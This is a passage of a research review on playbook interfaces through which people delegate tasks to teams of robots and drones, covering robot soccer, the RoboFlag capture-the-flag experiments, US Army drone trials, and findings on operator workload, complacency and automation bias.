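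If a play must be written with an enemy in mind, software looking for available plays might also miss useful plans. A search plan written for wartime would be a play, but an identical plan written for finding lost hikers would not. Dropping the condition seems better. The requirement for roles already excludes a route for a single aircraft with no assigned role, and a commander delegating a rescue gains little from knowing whether the plan's author had an enemy in mind.

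### One play in two notations

Young and Kott (2016), in *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots*, describe a task that would suit a playbook. An infantry platoon clears a building and normally has to leave a squad behind to keep it secure. They propose leaving a few small robots and sensors instead, so that the soldiers can move on. A simpler version for two aircraft is to watch a building for an hour, with one aircraft at the front and the other at the back. In the soccer notation, with conditions and tactics invented for aircraft, the play might look like this:

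```
PLAY Watch Building, Two Aircraft

APPLICABLE building_on_map two_aircraft_working
DONE completed watched_60_min
DONE failed entrance_unseen_2_min
DONE aborted !two_aircraft_working
TIMEOUT 5400

ROLE 1
watch_side front 300 120
none

ROLE 2
watch_side back 300 150
none
```

The exclamation mark means "not", and `none` ends a list of tactics. The numbers after each side are the aircraft's distance from the building and its altitude, in meters. The timeout, given in seconds, ends the play if the aircraft have not completed an hour's watch within 90 minutes.

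A simplified version using OPTaC's terms would be:

```
Watch Building      is_a        Surveillance Military Play
Watch Building      has_part    Watch Objective
Watch Objective     prescribes  60 minutes' surveillance of the building
Watch Building      specifies   Front Watcher Role, Back Watcher Role

Front Watcher Role  requires    keeping the front in view
                    permits     changing distance and altitude
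                    prohibits   leaving before the hour is up
Back Watcher Role   (the same, for the back)

Both roles          need        camera, radio link, enough fuel
Calling soldier     bears       Authority Role
Occupants           in_competition_with  calling soldier
```

The script is close to something a computer could run, but it gives no reason for an altitude of 120 meters and no indication of whether an aircraft may change it. The OPTaC version makes that permission explicit but leaves out the flying. They also differ in who can change what:

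| Part of the play | Who can change it in the soccer system | Who can change it in the army's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Which play to run | Software, by weighted chance | The commander, who can also switch plays midway |
| Which building, and for how long | The author | The commander |
| Which aircraft watches which side | Software, which may swap them during the play | The commander, with software identifying capable aircraft |
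| How many roles there are, and the task of each | The author | The author |
| What an aircraft may do without asking | The author of the tactics | Anyone with authority over the regulations |

An author could adapt the script for an operator by replacing some fixed values with blanks, but would have to choose them in advance. If the play has a blank for distance but not for altitude, a soldier who worries that the occupants will hear the aircraft can move the aircraft farther away but not higher. The soldier might still work around this limit, since Young and Kott would let an operator give a single robot a different task once the play is running.

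Filling in a blank can be difficult too. Young and Kott give the example of a controller who wants the robots to watch "a shed in the back". The robots may have no shed on their map, or may not have made the map yet. In the first prototype, the leader clicked on places instead of describing them, but that works only if the map shows the right place.

The soccer team's method of learning from results would also transfer poorly. Everyone can see a goal, but if the aircraft watch for an hour and report that nobody left, they may have missed somebody who slipped out through a side window. The software would raise the play's weight whether or not the report was correct.

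### Who writes and maintains the plays

CMDragons typically had about 15 plays. The playbook rarely stayed the same between games, and the team occasionally rewrote all of it within a few hours. According to Bowling and colleagues, most of that time went into inventing and testing plays, and much less into writing them in the play language. So a simpler notation would not have saved the team much work.

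A library also needs notes on how reliable each play is. RoboJackets, a student team at Georgia Tech, documents two main plays for its soccer robots. The more advanced one has had less testing and works only if the physical robots can pass, while the simpler one has more trouble scoring. None of this would appear in an `APPLICABLE` line unless somebody added it. Plays may also need to move to different machines. *Skills, Tactics and Plays for Distributed multi-robot control in Adversarial environments* (de Koning, Mendoza and colleagues, 2017) adapts the Carnegie Mellon approach, designed for a centrally controlled team, to distributed control in another RoboCup league.

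An army would have to revise its plays more slowly than a robot-soccer team, which can rewrite a play overnight because only the software has to follow the new version. Kasmier and colleagues based their categories of military play on doctrine and expert advice, and they want data from past missions to inform later versions. They also expect soldiers to drill with sets of plays and call them by short, standard names. If the army changed "Watch Building", it would have to retrain everyone who might call it, or a soldier would ask for the old play and get the new one.

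In *LLCoach*, Brienza, Musumeci and colleagues (2024) had language models write soccer plans before a match. In *A Behavior Architecture for Fast Humanoid Robot Door Traversals*, Calvert, Penco and colleagues (2024) built an interface that lets an operator assemble a humanoid robot's actions into a tree, edit them while the system is running and save them for reuse. Calvert and colleagues produced more than twenty working behaviors in a year, mostly for getting through different kinds of doors. If no stored behavior fits a door, the operator can make a new one on the spot, but is then also responsible for ordering the actions so that the robot doesn't fall over.

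## RoboFlag: experiments with plays in a game of capture the flag

Around 2003 Parasuraman's group began testing playbooks on people, using a robot version of capture the flag. The main results are in Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005), *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, which covers three experiments and a computer model. In each experiment, one person led a team of up to eight simulated robots against an equal number of opponents.

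### The game and its plays

RoboFlag came from Cornell University. Campbell, D'Andrea and colleagues describe it in *Experimental Demonstrations of Semi-Autonomous Control* as a testbed for vehicles that partly control themselves. Each team has a home zone, where its robots start, and a defense zone that holds its flag. The robots try to take the other team's flag and bring it home while protecting their own. A robot can travel 30 meters before it has to go home to refuel, and it sees only part of the field. Shankar, Jin and colleagues add in *Comparing the Usability of RoboFlag Interface Alternatives* that the system includes delays and incomplete information, so the operator sometimes has to decide without knowing where the opponents are.

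A companion paper, *Enhancing RoboFlag Users' Situational Awareness*, lists the plays in version 2.0 of the software. "Patrol" has a robot guard the center line, and "Chaser" has it look for and pursue the nearest opponents. "Decoy and Attack" is meant to capture the flag. The operator starts each play with a button.

The largest of the playbook experiments used three kinds of command (described by Furukawa, one of its co-authors, in *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface*). With waypoint control, the operator picked a destination and the robot went there. A play such as "circle defense", "circle offense" or "patrol border" started a preprogrammed behavior. A superplay combined several plays for a group of robots. The three superplays were offense, defense and mixed.

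This was a very simple form of delegation. No planner checked or completed the operator's plan, and the operator could change little about a play except which robots ran it. To make a patrol behave differently, the operator had to abandon the play and steer the robots by waypoints. The experiments therefore tested a menu of stored behaviors combined with manual control, which is only part of what Miller meant by a playbook.

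### Three experiments

In the first experiment, the opponent was unpredictably offensive or defensive. The delegation interface raised the mission success rate and shortened mission times. Stored plans are hard to use against such an opponent because the operator can't settle on one before the game starts, but this is also when being able to change plans quickly should help most.

The second experiment tested whether operators need manual control as well as plays. They performed better when they could use both, but rated their workload slightly higher. This is a small example of the trade-off that Miller and Parasuraman later described in their theory.

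For the third experiment, the researchers built eight interfaces that differed in two of Miller's dimensions of autonomy, abstraction (the kind of command available) and aggregation (the number of robots one command could cover).

| Commands available | One robot at a time | All robots together | Any number the operator selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plays only | Yes | No | Yes |
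| Superplays only | No | Yes | Yes |
| All three | No | No | Yes |

The interfaces in the right-hand column counted as flexible, and the one at the bottom was the most flexible. People did better with the flexible interfaces when there were four robots, but this advantage disappeared when there were eight.

An operator with all three kinds of command can still use plays alone, so the extra options can't make the best possible game any worse. If they stop helping, either they could add little or the work of choosing among them cancelled the benefit.

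The workload ratings partly support the second explanation. Participants reported more work with eight robots than with four, and more with waypoints alone than with plays or superplays. But Furukawa does not list the most flexible interface among the less demanding ones, and suspects that with eight robots the work of managing the options canceled their benefit.

Part of that work may be finding the right button. Version 2.0 showed its play buttons in no particular order. At Vanderbilt University, Shankar and colleagues grouped them into offense, defense and general plays, and asked 24 people to rate the old and new screens on a scale of 1 to 7. The rating for how easy it was to decide on a play rose from 2.75 to 6.33. People were also happier with the number of plays, although it had not changed. However, everyone had trained on the old screen first, so some of the improvement may have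 come from practice. The researchers also did not record the scores of the games. Even with the buttons grouped, the operator still has to work out which of eight robots needs a new order.

### A simulated operator

Parasuraman and colleagues also used a computer to simulate the operator's work. Furukawa's paper details one such simulation, built for the same eight interfaces. It divides the job into recognizing the state of the game, deciding what to do and giving the command. Each step takes a random amount of time and places demands on up to five mental resources: visual, auditory, cognitive, motor and speech. The model adds up these demands over a minute of play. In a simplified version of the calculation, a three-second step with a visual load of 5 and a cognitive load of 4 would add 3 × (5 + 4) = 27 to the total.

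Two assumptions drive the differences between interfaces. One is that decisions take longer when there are more options. The other is the probability that the operator will have to step in and correct the robots. For interfaces that let the operator select any number of robots, Furukawa used these values:

| Command | Four robots | Eight robots |
|---|---|---|
| Waypoint | 20% | 40% |
| Play | 10% | 20% |
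| Superplay | 5% | 10% |

For commands that applied to the whole team at once, the values were a quarter lower. (One of them appears in print as 0.75, presumably a misprint for 0.075.)

Furukawa ran the model 1,000 times for each interface and team size. Simulated workload was higher with eight robots than with four, and generally higher with waypoints alone than with plays. It was also high for the most flexible interface, particularly with eight robots. These results resembled the ratings people had given.

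The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the pattern was built into the model's assumptions. A model that doubles the chance of intervention when the team doubles will produce more work for eight robots, and one in which people take longer to choose from longer menus will penalize the most flexible interface. The statistical tests add little, because running the simulation more times can make even a small difference between conditions statistically significant.

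But the model badly underestimated the workload of the two interfaces for commanding all the robots together. When Furukawa raised their intervention probabilities to match the table above, the fit improved, which suggests that operators have to correct a team-wide order about as often as a more selective one. Furukawa made this adjustment after seeing the results, so it would need new data to confirm it. The model also estimates only workload, so it can show that flexibility might be tiring, but not that tiredness caused operators to lose the games.

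### Brittle plays

According to the researchers, manual control helped operators who already had plays because the plays were brittle. They worked in the situations their programmers had foreseen and poorly in others. Suppose two robots are patrolling the border and an opponent slips between them. An operator with waypoints can send the nearer robot to cut it off, while an operator with only plays has to wait or find another play that does something similar.

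If this account is right, people who have only plays should take longer to finish a mission. A 2005 experiment with unequal teams gives it some support. Its 12 paid participants had either more or fewer robots than the simulated opponent, and either a flexible or a restricted interface. Team size and interface both affected how well people did, and the researchers again linked slow execution to brittle automation. Earlier work found that restricting people to automation hurt them more when they had fewer robots, even against an opponent of equal strength.

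This last finding suggests another reason why flexibility stopped helping with eight robots. A team of four loses a quarter of its strength when one robot is stuck in an unsuitable play, while a team of eight loses only an eighth and may have a spare robot nearby to cover the gap. Correcting the play by hand would then be less useful, even for an operator with plenty of time. Both explanations could be true, but the workload explanation is a reason to simplify the interface, while this one implies that a large enough team can tolerate mediocre plays.

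### The cost of changing one's mind

In 2006 Squire, Trafton and Parasuraman studied what it costs operators to switch strategy, for example from attack to defense. Psychologists calculate a switch cost by comparing two averages:

```
switch cost = average time when the task changes
              − average time when the task stays the same
```

Suppose an operator who has just given an attacking order takes six seconds to give another one, but eight seconds to give a defensive one. The switch cost is the two-second difference. If the operator changes strategy ten times in a game, the robots spend an extra 20 seconds following the old plan.

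Squire and colleagues found a smaller switch cost with a flexible interface than with one that offered only fixed automation. A lower switch cost is useful against an opponent who keeps changing tactics, but it doesn't by itself make an operator faster. Suppose operators with plays alone take five seconds to repeat a strategy and eight to change it, while those with the flexible interface take seven and nine. The flexible interface has the lower switch cost, at two seconds instead of three, but is slower in both cases. Designers therefore need the average times for repeating and changing a strategy, as well as the difference between them.

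In a later RoboFlag experiment with teams of four or eight robots, people took longer to switch tasks when the level of automation was high than when it was low. Perhaps operators who have been leaving the details to the robots need a moment to work out what the robots are doing. The number of robots made no difference to how long switching took. So if choosing becomes too much work with eight robots, it is probably because there are more decisions to make, not because each switch is harder.

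### How far to trust the results

The experiment with unequal teams had only 12 participants, too few to show how much people differ. An operator with years of strategy game experience, for example, might easily handle eight robots and three kinds of command.

The opponents were also software. They could be unpredictably offensive or defensive, which is better than a fixed routine, but a human opponent could notice that the border patrol always leaves the same gap and keep using it. That would probably make plays-only control look worse. On the other hand, people who play against the same program many times can learn its habits and get more out of manual control than they would against an unfamiliar opponent.

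The quality of the plays is a bigger problem. If the programmers had written a better "patrol border", the operators might have had less reason to override it, and the flexible interface might have had less of an advantage. The experiments don't show whether all stored plays need a manual backup or only these particular ones did. Later army trials addressed this more directly by giving operators situations that their plays fitted badly.

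Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin ran two disaster-response experiments, one with a simulated robot and one with a real one. Operators who could choose when to change the robot's level of autonomy navigated better than operators with a single mode, such as pure remote control. This gives some support from outside the game for letting operators choose, but each experiment used a single robot without plays, so the results don't show whether that choice helps operators coordinate a team.

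RoboFlag players also had no other tasks. Soldiers must answer radios and look after their own safety, and simulations for the US Army suggested that such tasks severely limit their ability to supervise even one uncrewed vehicle. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, who report this finding, called the RoboFlag evidence for delegation preliminary and asked whether the benefits would last under high workload and stress. The question was reasonable, because the advantage had already disappeared when the team grew from four robots to eight.

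### Directing a team or one robot at a time

Instead of calling plays for a group, an operator can attend to each robot in turn. Goodrich, McLain and colleagues (2007), in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, call this "sequencing" and contrast it with a "playbook style", a name they took from Miller, in which the operator forms subteams and gives them high-level orders. Sequencing works for independent jobs. When robots have to cooperate, *Mixed-initiative multirobot control in USAR*, a paper on urban search and rescue, warns that sequencing forces the operator to predict what several machines will be doing at once, which makes timing mistakes more likely.

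Goodrich and colleagues ran four experiments with 80 people. None directly compared the two styles, but in one the operators changed style on their own. Their task was to guide three simulated robots to a series of goals. The researchers modeled how fast people would be if they went from robot to robot. In the most complex environment, people who had to steer two or more robots by hand were faster than the model predicted. They had switched from sending each robot to its own goal to spreading the robots out, moving whichever was close to a goal and ignoring goals far from any robot, much like a zone defense in sport. The software had no such play, and people invented it under pressure. This suggests that thinking in team plans comes naturally, but not that they would have done as well with a plan someone else had written.

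In another experiment, 11 people directed three robots that had to tag three opponents. Tagging took two robots at once. A game of Tetris occasionally interrupted the operator, who could then neither see nor command the team. One command moved the whole team to a chosen point. Very few people used it when the robots stopped on arrival, but more did when the robots could then search for and follow opponents without a new command. Compared with a similar setup that had no team command, the version with this added behavior kept the robots in contact with opponents less often while the operator was attending to them, but much more often during the interruptions. Team commands seem to be more useful when the robots have something sensible to do after completing them.

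Leaving robots alone can make operators slower to notice problems. In a third experiment, 16 people guided a robot through a maze while doing arithmetic. They were slower to notice that the robot had stopped when it was following waypoints by itself than when they were steering it. An alarm and a flashing icon removed the difference. The same delay could easily occur with a play, since the operator calls it in order to look at something else.

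The results of the remaining experiment don't fit well with those from RoboFlag. Thirty people planned a mission in which three robots had to cross dangerous terrain and reach three places at the same time or in sequence. Some displays let them adjust arrival times or the risk to each robot, and the software found the paths. A map display let them change one robot's path, and the software then altered the others to keep the timing right. People found the map harder to use, and the plans they made with it exposed the robots to more risk.

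Control over the details made things worse here, whereas it had helped in RoboFlag. This is probably because the path planner already knew about the terrain and the risks, so a person who redrew a path usually made it worse. In RoboFlag, by contrast, an operator could see an opponent coming through a gap when the play had no way to respond. Goodrich and colleagues concluded that it may be better to let operators adjust the qualities that matter to a coordinated plan, such as timing and risk, than the movements of each robot. They still wanted operators to have the map, because when the task put certain areas off limits, people decided faster with it than with any other display.

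## US Army trials: plays against scripts and manual tools

RoboFlag players had only one job, and the US Army wanted to know whether plays would still help operators who also had to search live video, answer messages and fire weapons. Its Aeroflightdynamics Directorate sponsored tests of playbooks in a simulator and, in 2009 and 2011, in flights at two California bases. Researchers also put operators in situations that no play fitted, to see whether using plays had made them less able to cope.

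### The simulator

The Army's test bed is MUSIM, the Multiple UAV Simulator, a simulated ground station for drones (unmanned aerial vehicles, or UAVs). *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control* (Fern, Draper and colleagues, 2018) describes a version that simulates up to five fixed-wing drones. The left half of its 30-inch screen has a map, a panel of menus and a chat room. The right half shows the video from each drone, with a larger window for the camera the operator is using. The operator points that camera with a hand controller, which also has buttons for tracking a vehicle, aiming a laser at it and firing.

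Without plays, an operator flies each drone by placing and dragging waypoints on the map, and points each camera separately. A drone can be on the right course with its camera aimed at the wrong place, so the operator has to monitor both. A play controls both flight and camera, for one drone or several.

The version that Fern and colleagues tested had three plays. "Surveillance" sends drones to circle one or more places and aims their cameras there. "Route Recon" has drones fly around a stretch of road while their cameras sweep along it. "Prosecute Target" prepares an attack on a vehicle the operator has selected. The operator can pick the drones for a play or let the software choose from those the operator controls.

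Operators could adjust much less than in the Honeywell prototype. They could choose the place and the drones, but speed and altitude were fixed throughout. The software still did some planning, as it calculated each Route Recon flight path from the positions of the drones and the road at the time of the call.

The Army also had more ambitious plays in mind, such as "Troops in Contact", for soldiers under fire. In one illustration, a single call sends a Predator drone to watch over the soldiers and look for ways out, a smaller Shadow to show the surroundings, and a Fire Scout helicopter to drop medical supplies. Without the play, an operator would have to find three suitable aircraft and give each a different job while the soldiers waited.

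### Attacking a target in six actions, four or two

The Army's example of how a play saves the operator work is prosecuting, or attacking, a target vehicle. One drone aims a laser at the vehicle and another carries the missile. An operator using individual commands, which the Army called tools, has to carry out all six steps of the attack. A script is a stored sequence that automates some of them.

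| Step | With tools | With a script | With a play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm the laser | Operator | Software | Software |
| Aim the laser at the target | Operator | Software | Software |
| Send the coordinates to the armed drone | Operator | Software | Software |
| Switch to the armed drone | Operator | Operator | Software |
| Arm the missile | Operator | Operator | Software |
| Fire | Operator | Operator | Operator |
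| **Operator's actions, including selecting the script or play** | **6** | **4** | **2** |

The script automates only the first drone's task, so the operator still has to switch to the other drone and prepare its weapon. The play coordinates both drones. This saves the operator more work than the difference between four actions and two, because switching drones also requires working out where the new one is and what its camera is showing.

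In all three versions a person gives the order to fire. The steps before it may still be useful, because an operator who arms the laser, checks the coordinates and switches views has several chances to notice that the vehicle is the wrong one. The play doesn't require a pause between calling it and firing, so the operator has to make that check deliberately.

Reducing the time an operator spends on each drone can increase the number they can handle. A common estimate of this number uses neglect time (how long a vehicle can work well without attention) and service time (how long the operator then takes to deal with it).

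```
vehicles per operator = neglect time / service time + 1
```

If a drone can be left for 50 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, one operator can manage 50 / 10 + 1 = 6 drones. If a play cuts that attention to 5 seconds, the number rises to 11. But the formula assumes that the drones need attention at different times, which isn't true when an attack uses two drones at once or an ambush makes every camera important. A realistic number will therefore be lower. Plays that handle several drones together help in these situations.

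In 2009 Lisa Fern and Robert Shively compared tools, scripts and plays in a simulation. With plays, people acquired and attacked targets fastest, had the highest percentage of correct hits on a secondary task, and reported the lowest workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire.

The shorter time to attack is the least surprising result. Someone who only selects a play and fires will usually finish before someone who performs all six steps, provided the software does the other five properly. The secondary task is more informative because no play performed it for the operator. If people did it better with plays, they probably had spare attention, which is the benefit Miller and his colleagues had promised. The comparison with scripts shows that plays can improve on simpler automation as well as on manual work. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from coordinating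 two drones and how much from automating more steps, because the play did both.

### Flights at Fort Ord and Fort Hunter Liggett

The Army first demonstrated its delegation interface in flight at Fort Ord on April 23, 2009, and again at Fort Hunter Liggett on May 19, 2011. Each demonstration combined two real vehicles with two simulated ones.

| | Fort Ord, 2009 | Fort Hunter Liggett, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
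| Real vehicles | Yamaha RMAX uncrewed helicopter; MAX Rover ground robot from Carnegie Mellon | Yamaha RMAX; Boeing ScanEagle fixed-wing drone |
| Simulated vehicles | Shadow and Sky Warrior drones | Two drones |
| Setting | Military operation in a town | Missions including targeting and convoy support |
| Main purpose | Initial proof of concept | Testing the Army's highest-priority plays and collecting data on operators |

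At Fort Ord, the real helicopter and ground robot together delivered a load slung beneath the helicopter. The interface let the operator monitor and control four sensors or other payloads, and it included voice control from the Air Force. The demonstration showed that a play could direct real machines of different kinds. A simulator can't establish this, because a real helicopter drifts in the wind and can lose its radio link halfway through a delivery.

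The Army's 2011 flights, conducted under a research agreement with Boeing, tested plays for scouting a route, supporting a convoy and helping troops in contact. One vehicle's sensor could direct another's to the same place. This time the goals included collecting data on the operator's performance and workload.

Unlike Fern and Shively's experiment, neither event compared plays with another way of controlling the same vehicles. The Army listed low workload and good awareness of the situation among the features of the 2009 interface, but without such a comparison these benefits cannot be credited to the plays. No one person controlled four real vehicles in either event. The simulated drones added to the operator's work, but they could not crash into anything and posed far fewer engineering problems.

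### Two operators and a shared pool of drones

When Fern and colleagues wrote, each drone usually had a crew of two. Giving one person several drones would save staff, but they cite earlier work in which operators struggled to process information from three or more sources and left some of their drones underused. They instead tried having two operators share a larger pool of drones, so that one could hand over a drone when the other had an urgent target.

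Six pairs of friends or co-workers took part, all men aged 19 to 25. They had no military, piloting or drone experience, but all played video games for at least ten hours a week. One partner watched the entrance of a building in a dense town, and the other watched a road in the suburbs. Each pair shared either three or five drones. Both partners could see the video from every camera, but only one could control a given drone at a time, and that person had to approve any transfer.

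Each eight-minute mission included about 30 civilian vehicles and six to eight military ones. Operators had to mark the civilian vehicles as friendly and track the military ones until they stopped. Sometimes a gun appeared in the back of a military vehicle, which made it a "high-value target". Operators then had to find the vehicle with a second drone's camera, confirm its identity and attack it. They also received occasional questions by chat, such as how many drones they were controlling.

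Each pair worked in three conditions, in an order that varied between pairs:

- **Manual:** the operator steered the drones and cameras separately.
- **Tools:** the operator also had three camera aids. One showed what each camera was looking at and which drones could get a good view of a place. Another adjusted the zoom to keep the same area of ground in view, and the last linked cameras so that they pointed at the same spot.
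- **Plays:** the operator had Surveillance, Route Recon and Prosecute Target.

In the 2018 study, "tools" meant extra help with the cameras. In the 2009 comparison, the word had meant the individual commands for doing a job by hand, which were part of the manual condition in the 2018 study.

The Prosecute Target play also did less than in the Army's earlier example. It locked the cameras on the vehicle and put the laser and missile on standby, but the operator still had to activate the laser and then fire. Calling the play and completing the attack took three actions, one fewer than doing the final sequence by hand. Most of the time saved must have come from elsewhere, probably from pointing the second camera.

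### How the scoring worked

Fern and colleagues measured each task separately and combined the results into a score that gave more weight to the urgent tasks. Participants could see the scoring rules throughout.

| Task | Number per mission | Points if correct | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack a high-value target | 2–4 | 50 | 100 for attacking any other vehicle |
| Track a military vehicle | 6–8 | 20 | 10 for a miss |
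| Mark a civilian vehicle | 30 | 5 | 2 for a miss |
| Answer a chat message | 6 | 10 | 5 for a miss |

The final score was a percentage of the highest possible total. Suppose a mission has four high-value targets, eight military vehicles, 30 civilian vehicles and six messages. The maximum is 200 + 160 + 150 + 60 = 570 points. An operator who attacks two of the targets, tracks five military vehicles, marks 20 civilian vehicles and answers four messages earns, after deductions, 100 + 70 + 80 + 30 = 280 points, or 49 percent. One attack on a wrong vehicle would cut the total to 180 points, or 32 percent.

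That penalty is sensible, but it makes the combined score hard to interpret. An operator could get a low score by missing many vehicles or by working well but making one terrible mistake. The separate attack figures don't show which happened, because they give correct attacks as a share of available targets and leave out attacks on the wrong vehicle. An army evaluating a weapon system would want wrong attacks reported separately.

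### Where plays helped

| Measure | Manual | Tools | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-value targets attacked | 56% | 32% | 60% |
| Time to attack in town | 64.5 s | 32.2 s | 33.1 s |
| Civilian vehicles marked | 58% | 60% | 66% |
| Chat messages answered | 64% | 54% | 55% |
| Time to answer a message | 28.4 s | 32.1 s | 23.6 s |
| Combined score | 62% | 48% | 66% |

Plays had their clearest advantage over manual control in town, where they roughly halved the time to attack. On the suburban road, the three conditions took about equally long. Fern and colleagues attribute the difference to the tall buildings and many other vehicles in town, which made it hard to find a target again with a second camera. Plays and camera aids could pass on where the first camera was pointed. On an open road, an operator could easily find the vehicle without this help.

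Operators also marked more civilian vehicles when using plays than in either of the other conditions. Since no play marked vehicles automatically, Fern and colleagues suggest that the operators had more attention to spare, much as in the 2009 study. Surveillance and Route Recon may also have helped with the marking itself by keeping the cameras pointed at places where civilian vehicles appeared, which would make the result weaker evidence of spare attention.

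People did not attack a significantly larger share of high-value targets with plays than with manual control, and tracking accuracy was 59 percent in all conditions. Workload ratings didn't differ either, averaging about half the scale whether people had plays, camera aids or neither, and whether they shared three drones or five.

Plays had the highest average combined score, but it was not statistically different from the manual score. Both were clearly better than the score with camera aids. The study's abstract presents plays as better overall. It would be fairer to say that they sped up a difficult part of the job and helped with one routine task, but that it is unclear whether they improved overall performance.

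Operators using plays answered chat messages faster than manual operators but answered fewer of them. Fern and colleagues see the faster replies as another possible sign of spare attention, and the lower response rate as a possible sign of "tunneling", in which people concentrate on the camera work and neglect everything else. The lower response rate may also explain the faster replies. If busy operators skipped messages that arrived at bad moments, their average reply time would fall even if they had no more attention to spare. The difference in messages answered was small, averaging less than one of the six per mission.

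Fern and colleagues had predicted that both plays and camera aids would improve performance, but the aids produced poor results. The researchers think people couldn't easily tell when each aid would be useful. A play's name told the operator what job it would do, whereas an aid that keeps the zoom constant might help with several jobs or none. Participants still rated plays and aids equally useful, at an average of 6.75 out of 7. Many of them also thought the aids had made their attacks worse, so a high questionnaire rating is weak evidence that an interface helps.

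One participant thought plays were best for setting up surveillance and linked cameras were better for an attack. The study tested these aids in separate conditions, so nobody could combine them. The combination would have been worth testing, because a practical playbook needs good manual tools for the parts of a job that its plays don't cover.

Pairs of operators had a better combined score when sharing five drones than when sharing three, 62 percent against 55. The difference in score between the control conditions did not depend significantly on the number of drones, whereas in RoboFlag the benefit of flexible interfaces disappeared when the team grew from four robots to eight. But two people shared the five drones, while one person controlled all eight robots in RoboFlag, so the benefit could still disappear with larger teams of drones.

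### When plays don't fit

The plays in this study matched the operators' tasks unusually well, with one each for watching a place, watching a road and attacking targets. Fern and colleagues warn that the benefit depended on this match. They expect a small set of plays to fit badly where tasks change often, so it is important that operators can modify the plays easily.

"Non-optimal play environment", or NOPE, is the term Miller and his colleagues use for a situation that the library doesn't cover well. They divide these broadly into situations for which no play exists and those for which the available plays fit poorly. If a target in the Army simulator drove off the road into a wood, neither Surveillance nor Route Recon would follow it, and the operator would have to steer a drone by hand. A poor fit is harder to recognize. A Surveillance play aimed at the front of a building will run correctly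 and produce a clear picture even if people are leaving unseen through a back door.

An operator who searches the menu and finds no suitable play loses time but knows that manual control is necessary. A poorly fitting play can do more damage because it gives the operator a reason to stop looking. A play that fit when the operator called it may also stop fitting later, for example when a convoy splits and the play continues to follow only one half.

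Miller's group worried that regular use of plays might make people perform worse in these situations. Operators might become complacent, expect a play to work when it can't, lose practice at manual control, or show automation bias. Researchers have long studied complacency and automation bias in cockpits and control rooms.

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments by Parasuraman and Manzey, reports that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Playbooks create this situation on purpose, since an operator calls a Surveillance play to be free to mark vehicles or answer messages. A more useful play lets the operator take on more of this other work. The review finds complacency in both experts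 and beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it.

Automation bias means giving too much weight to what an automated aid indicates. It can cause omission errors, in which the operator misses a problem because the aid did not point it out. For example, a drone operator might not search a side street because Route Recon is covering the main road. It can also cause commission errors, in which the operator follows the aid when it is wrong, such as by accepting the drone that the software picked for an attack even though that drone's view is blocked. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that training and instructions don't prevent the bias, and that it can affect teams as well as individuals. A second operator who sees the same camera picture might therefore miss the back door too.

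These findings come mostly from systems that monitor something or give advice. A play differs in that the operator chooses it and knows roughly what it is supposed to do. That could make its limits easier to remember, which is one of the main arguments for adaptable automation. But the operator also has to decide that a play is suitable, and may be slow to admit that the decision was wrong. Experiments can test whether choosing a play protects people from complacency or only gives them a different reason for it.

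### Operators without a suitable play

Miller's group ran three experiments on some of these conditions for the Army. Shaw and colleagues, including Miller, Parasuraman and Fern, described an experiment of this kind in 2010. Participants supervised three drones in MUSIM with access to different levels of automation, ranging from manual control to plays. The researchers varied the workload by changing how often events occurred. They also added an unexpected event that the higher levels of automation could not handle well, so participants had to handle it manually.

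Operators with plays responded to this event fastest, provided they could also return to manual control, and they did better on the ordinary tasks under both workloads. So in this experiment, having plays did not slow operators when they had to work without one. The need for manual control is consistent with the RoboFlag finding that operators needed a way around brittle plays.

It may seem odd that plays would speed up a response in which nobody could use them. The likeliest reason is that the plays kept the other drones busy, so the operator noticed the event sooner and had more time for it. The total response time combines several things, which the following invented figures separate:

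| Part of the response | Operator with plays | Operator without plays |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the event | 10 s | 20 s |
| Realizing that no play fits | 4 s | 0 s |
| Steering the drone by hand | 16 s | 14 s |
| **Total** | **30 s** | **34 s** |

In this example, the operator with plays is four seconds faster overall but slower at every stage after noticing the event. Someone who looked only at the total time would miss the loss of manual skill. The total may be what matters to an army, as long as plays continue to run the other drones. If all the plays failed at once, the operator would lose the ten-second advantage in noticing the event and still be slower at manual control. An experiment could detect the loss of skill by recording when operators first look at the event and when they first touch the controls.

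Fast responses to obvious problems also don't show that operators will discover hidden ones. When a vehicle obviously needs manual attention, a good response depends mostly on speed. In the back door case, the operator has to doubt a play that seems to be working.

### What "no significant difference" can establish

Several results in the two-operator study are null, meaning that the researchers found no statistically significant difference between conditions. With small samples, null results usually show only that the experiment could not detect a difference, not that the conditions are equally good.

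Plays had a combined score of 66.2 percent and manual control 61.6, a difference of 4.6 points. The 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the published test statistic, runs from about 3 points in favor of manual control to 12 points in favor of plays. The data are therefore compatible with plays being slightly worse, no different or considerably better, but they make a large disadvantage for plays, such as 15 points, unlikely.

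Even that interval is probably too narrow. The analysis treated the 12 participants' scores as independent, but partners shared the same drones. If one kept three, the other had fewer to use, so each partner's score depended partly on the other's choices. With only six pairs, one especially good or bad pair could have shifted the averages noticeably.

Surprise events make the problem worse, because each event can surprise a person only once. A researcher can time someone marking dozens of civilian vehicles, but may get only one useful measurement of how that person reacts when no play fits. Suppose 12 people have plays and 12 others don't, and response times within each group have a standard deviation of 20 seconds. The margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 17 seconds. If plays slowed people by 10 seconds, which could easily matter with soldiers under fire, an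 experiment of this size would detect the effect only about one time in five.

A researcher who wants to show that plays do no harm has to decide in advance how much harm would matter. If the Army could accept a delay of up to five seconds, the whole confidence interval for the delay would have to lie below five seconds. With response times as variable as in this example, that would take several hundred people or a measurement method that reduces the variation.

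More participants would not make up for the study's short duration. Fern and colleagues' participants learned to control the drones by hand during the same study in which they used the plays, so they had no time to forget how. Their missions lasted eight minutes, and complacency may take longer to develop, particularly if the plays nearly always work. In the battlefield experiment by Rovira and others, bad advice did more damage when it came from the more reliable aid. A playbook that works well for months could similarly leave its operators less prepared for a failure. To test this, researchers would need to bring operators back after months of regular work with plays, give them an unfamiliar situation, and compare them with an equally experienced group who had worked by hand.

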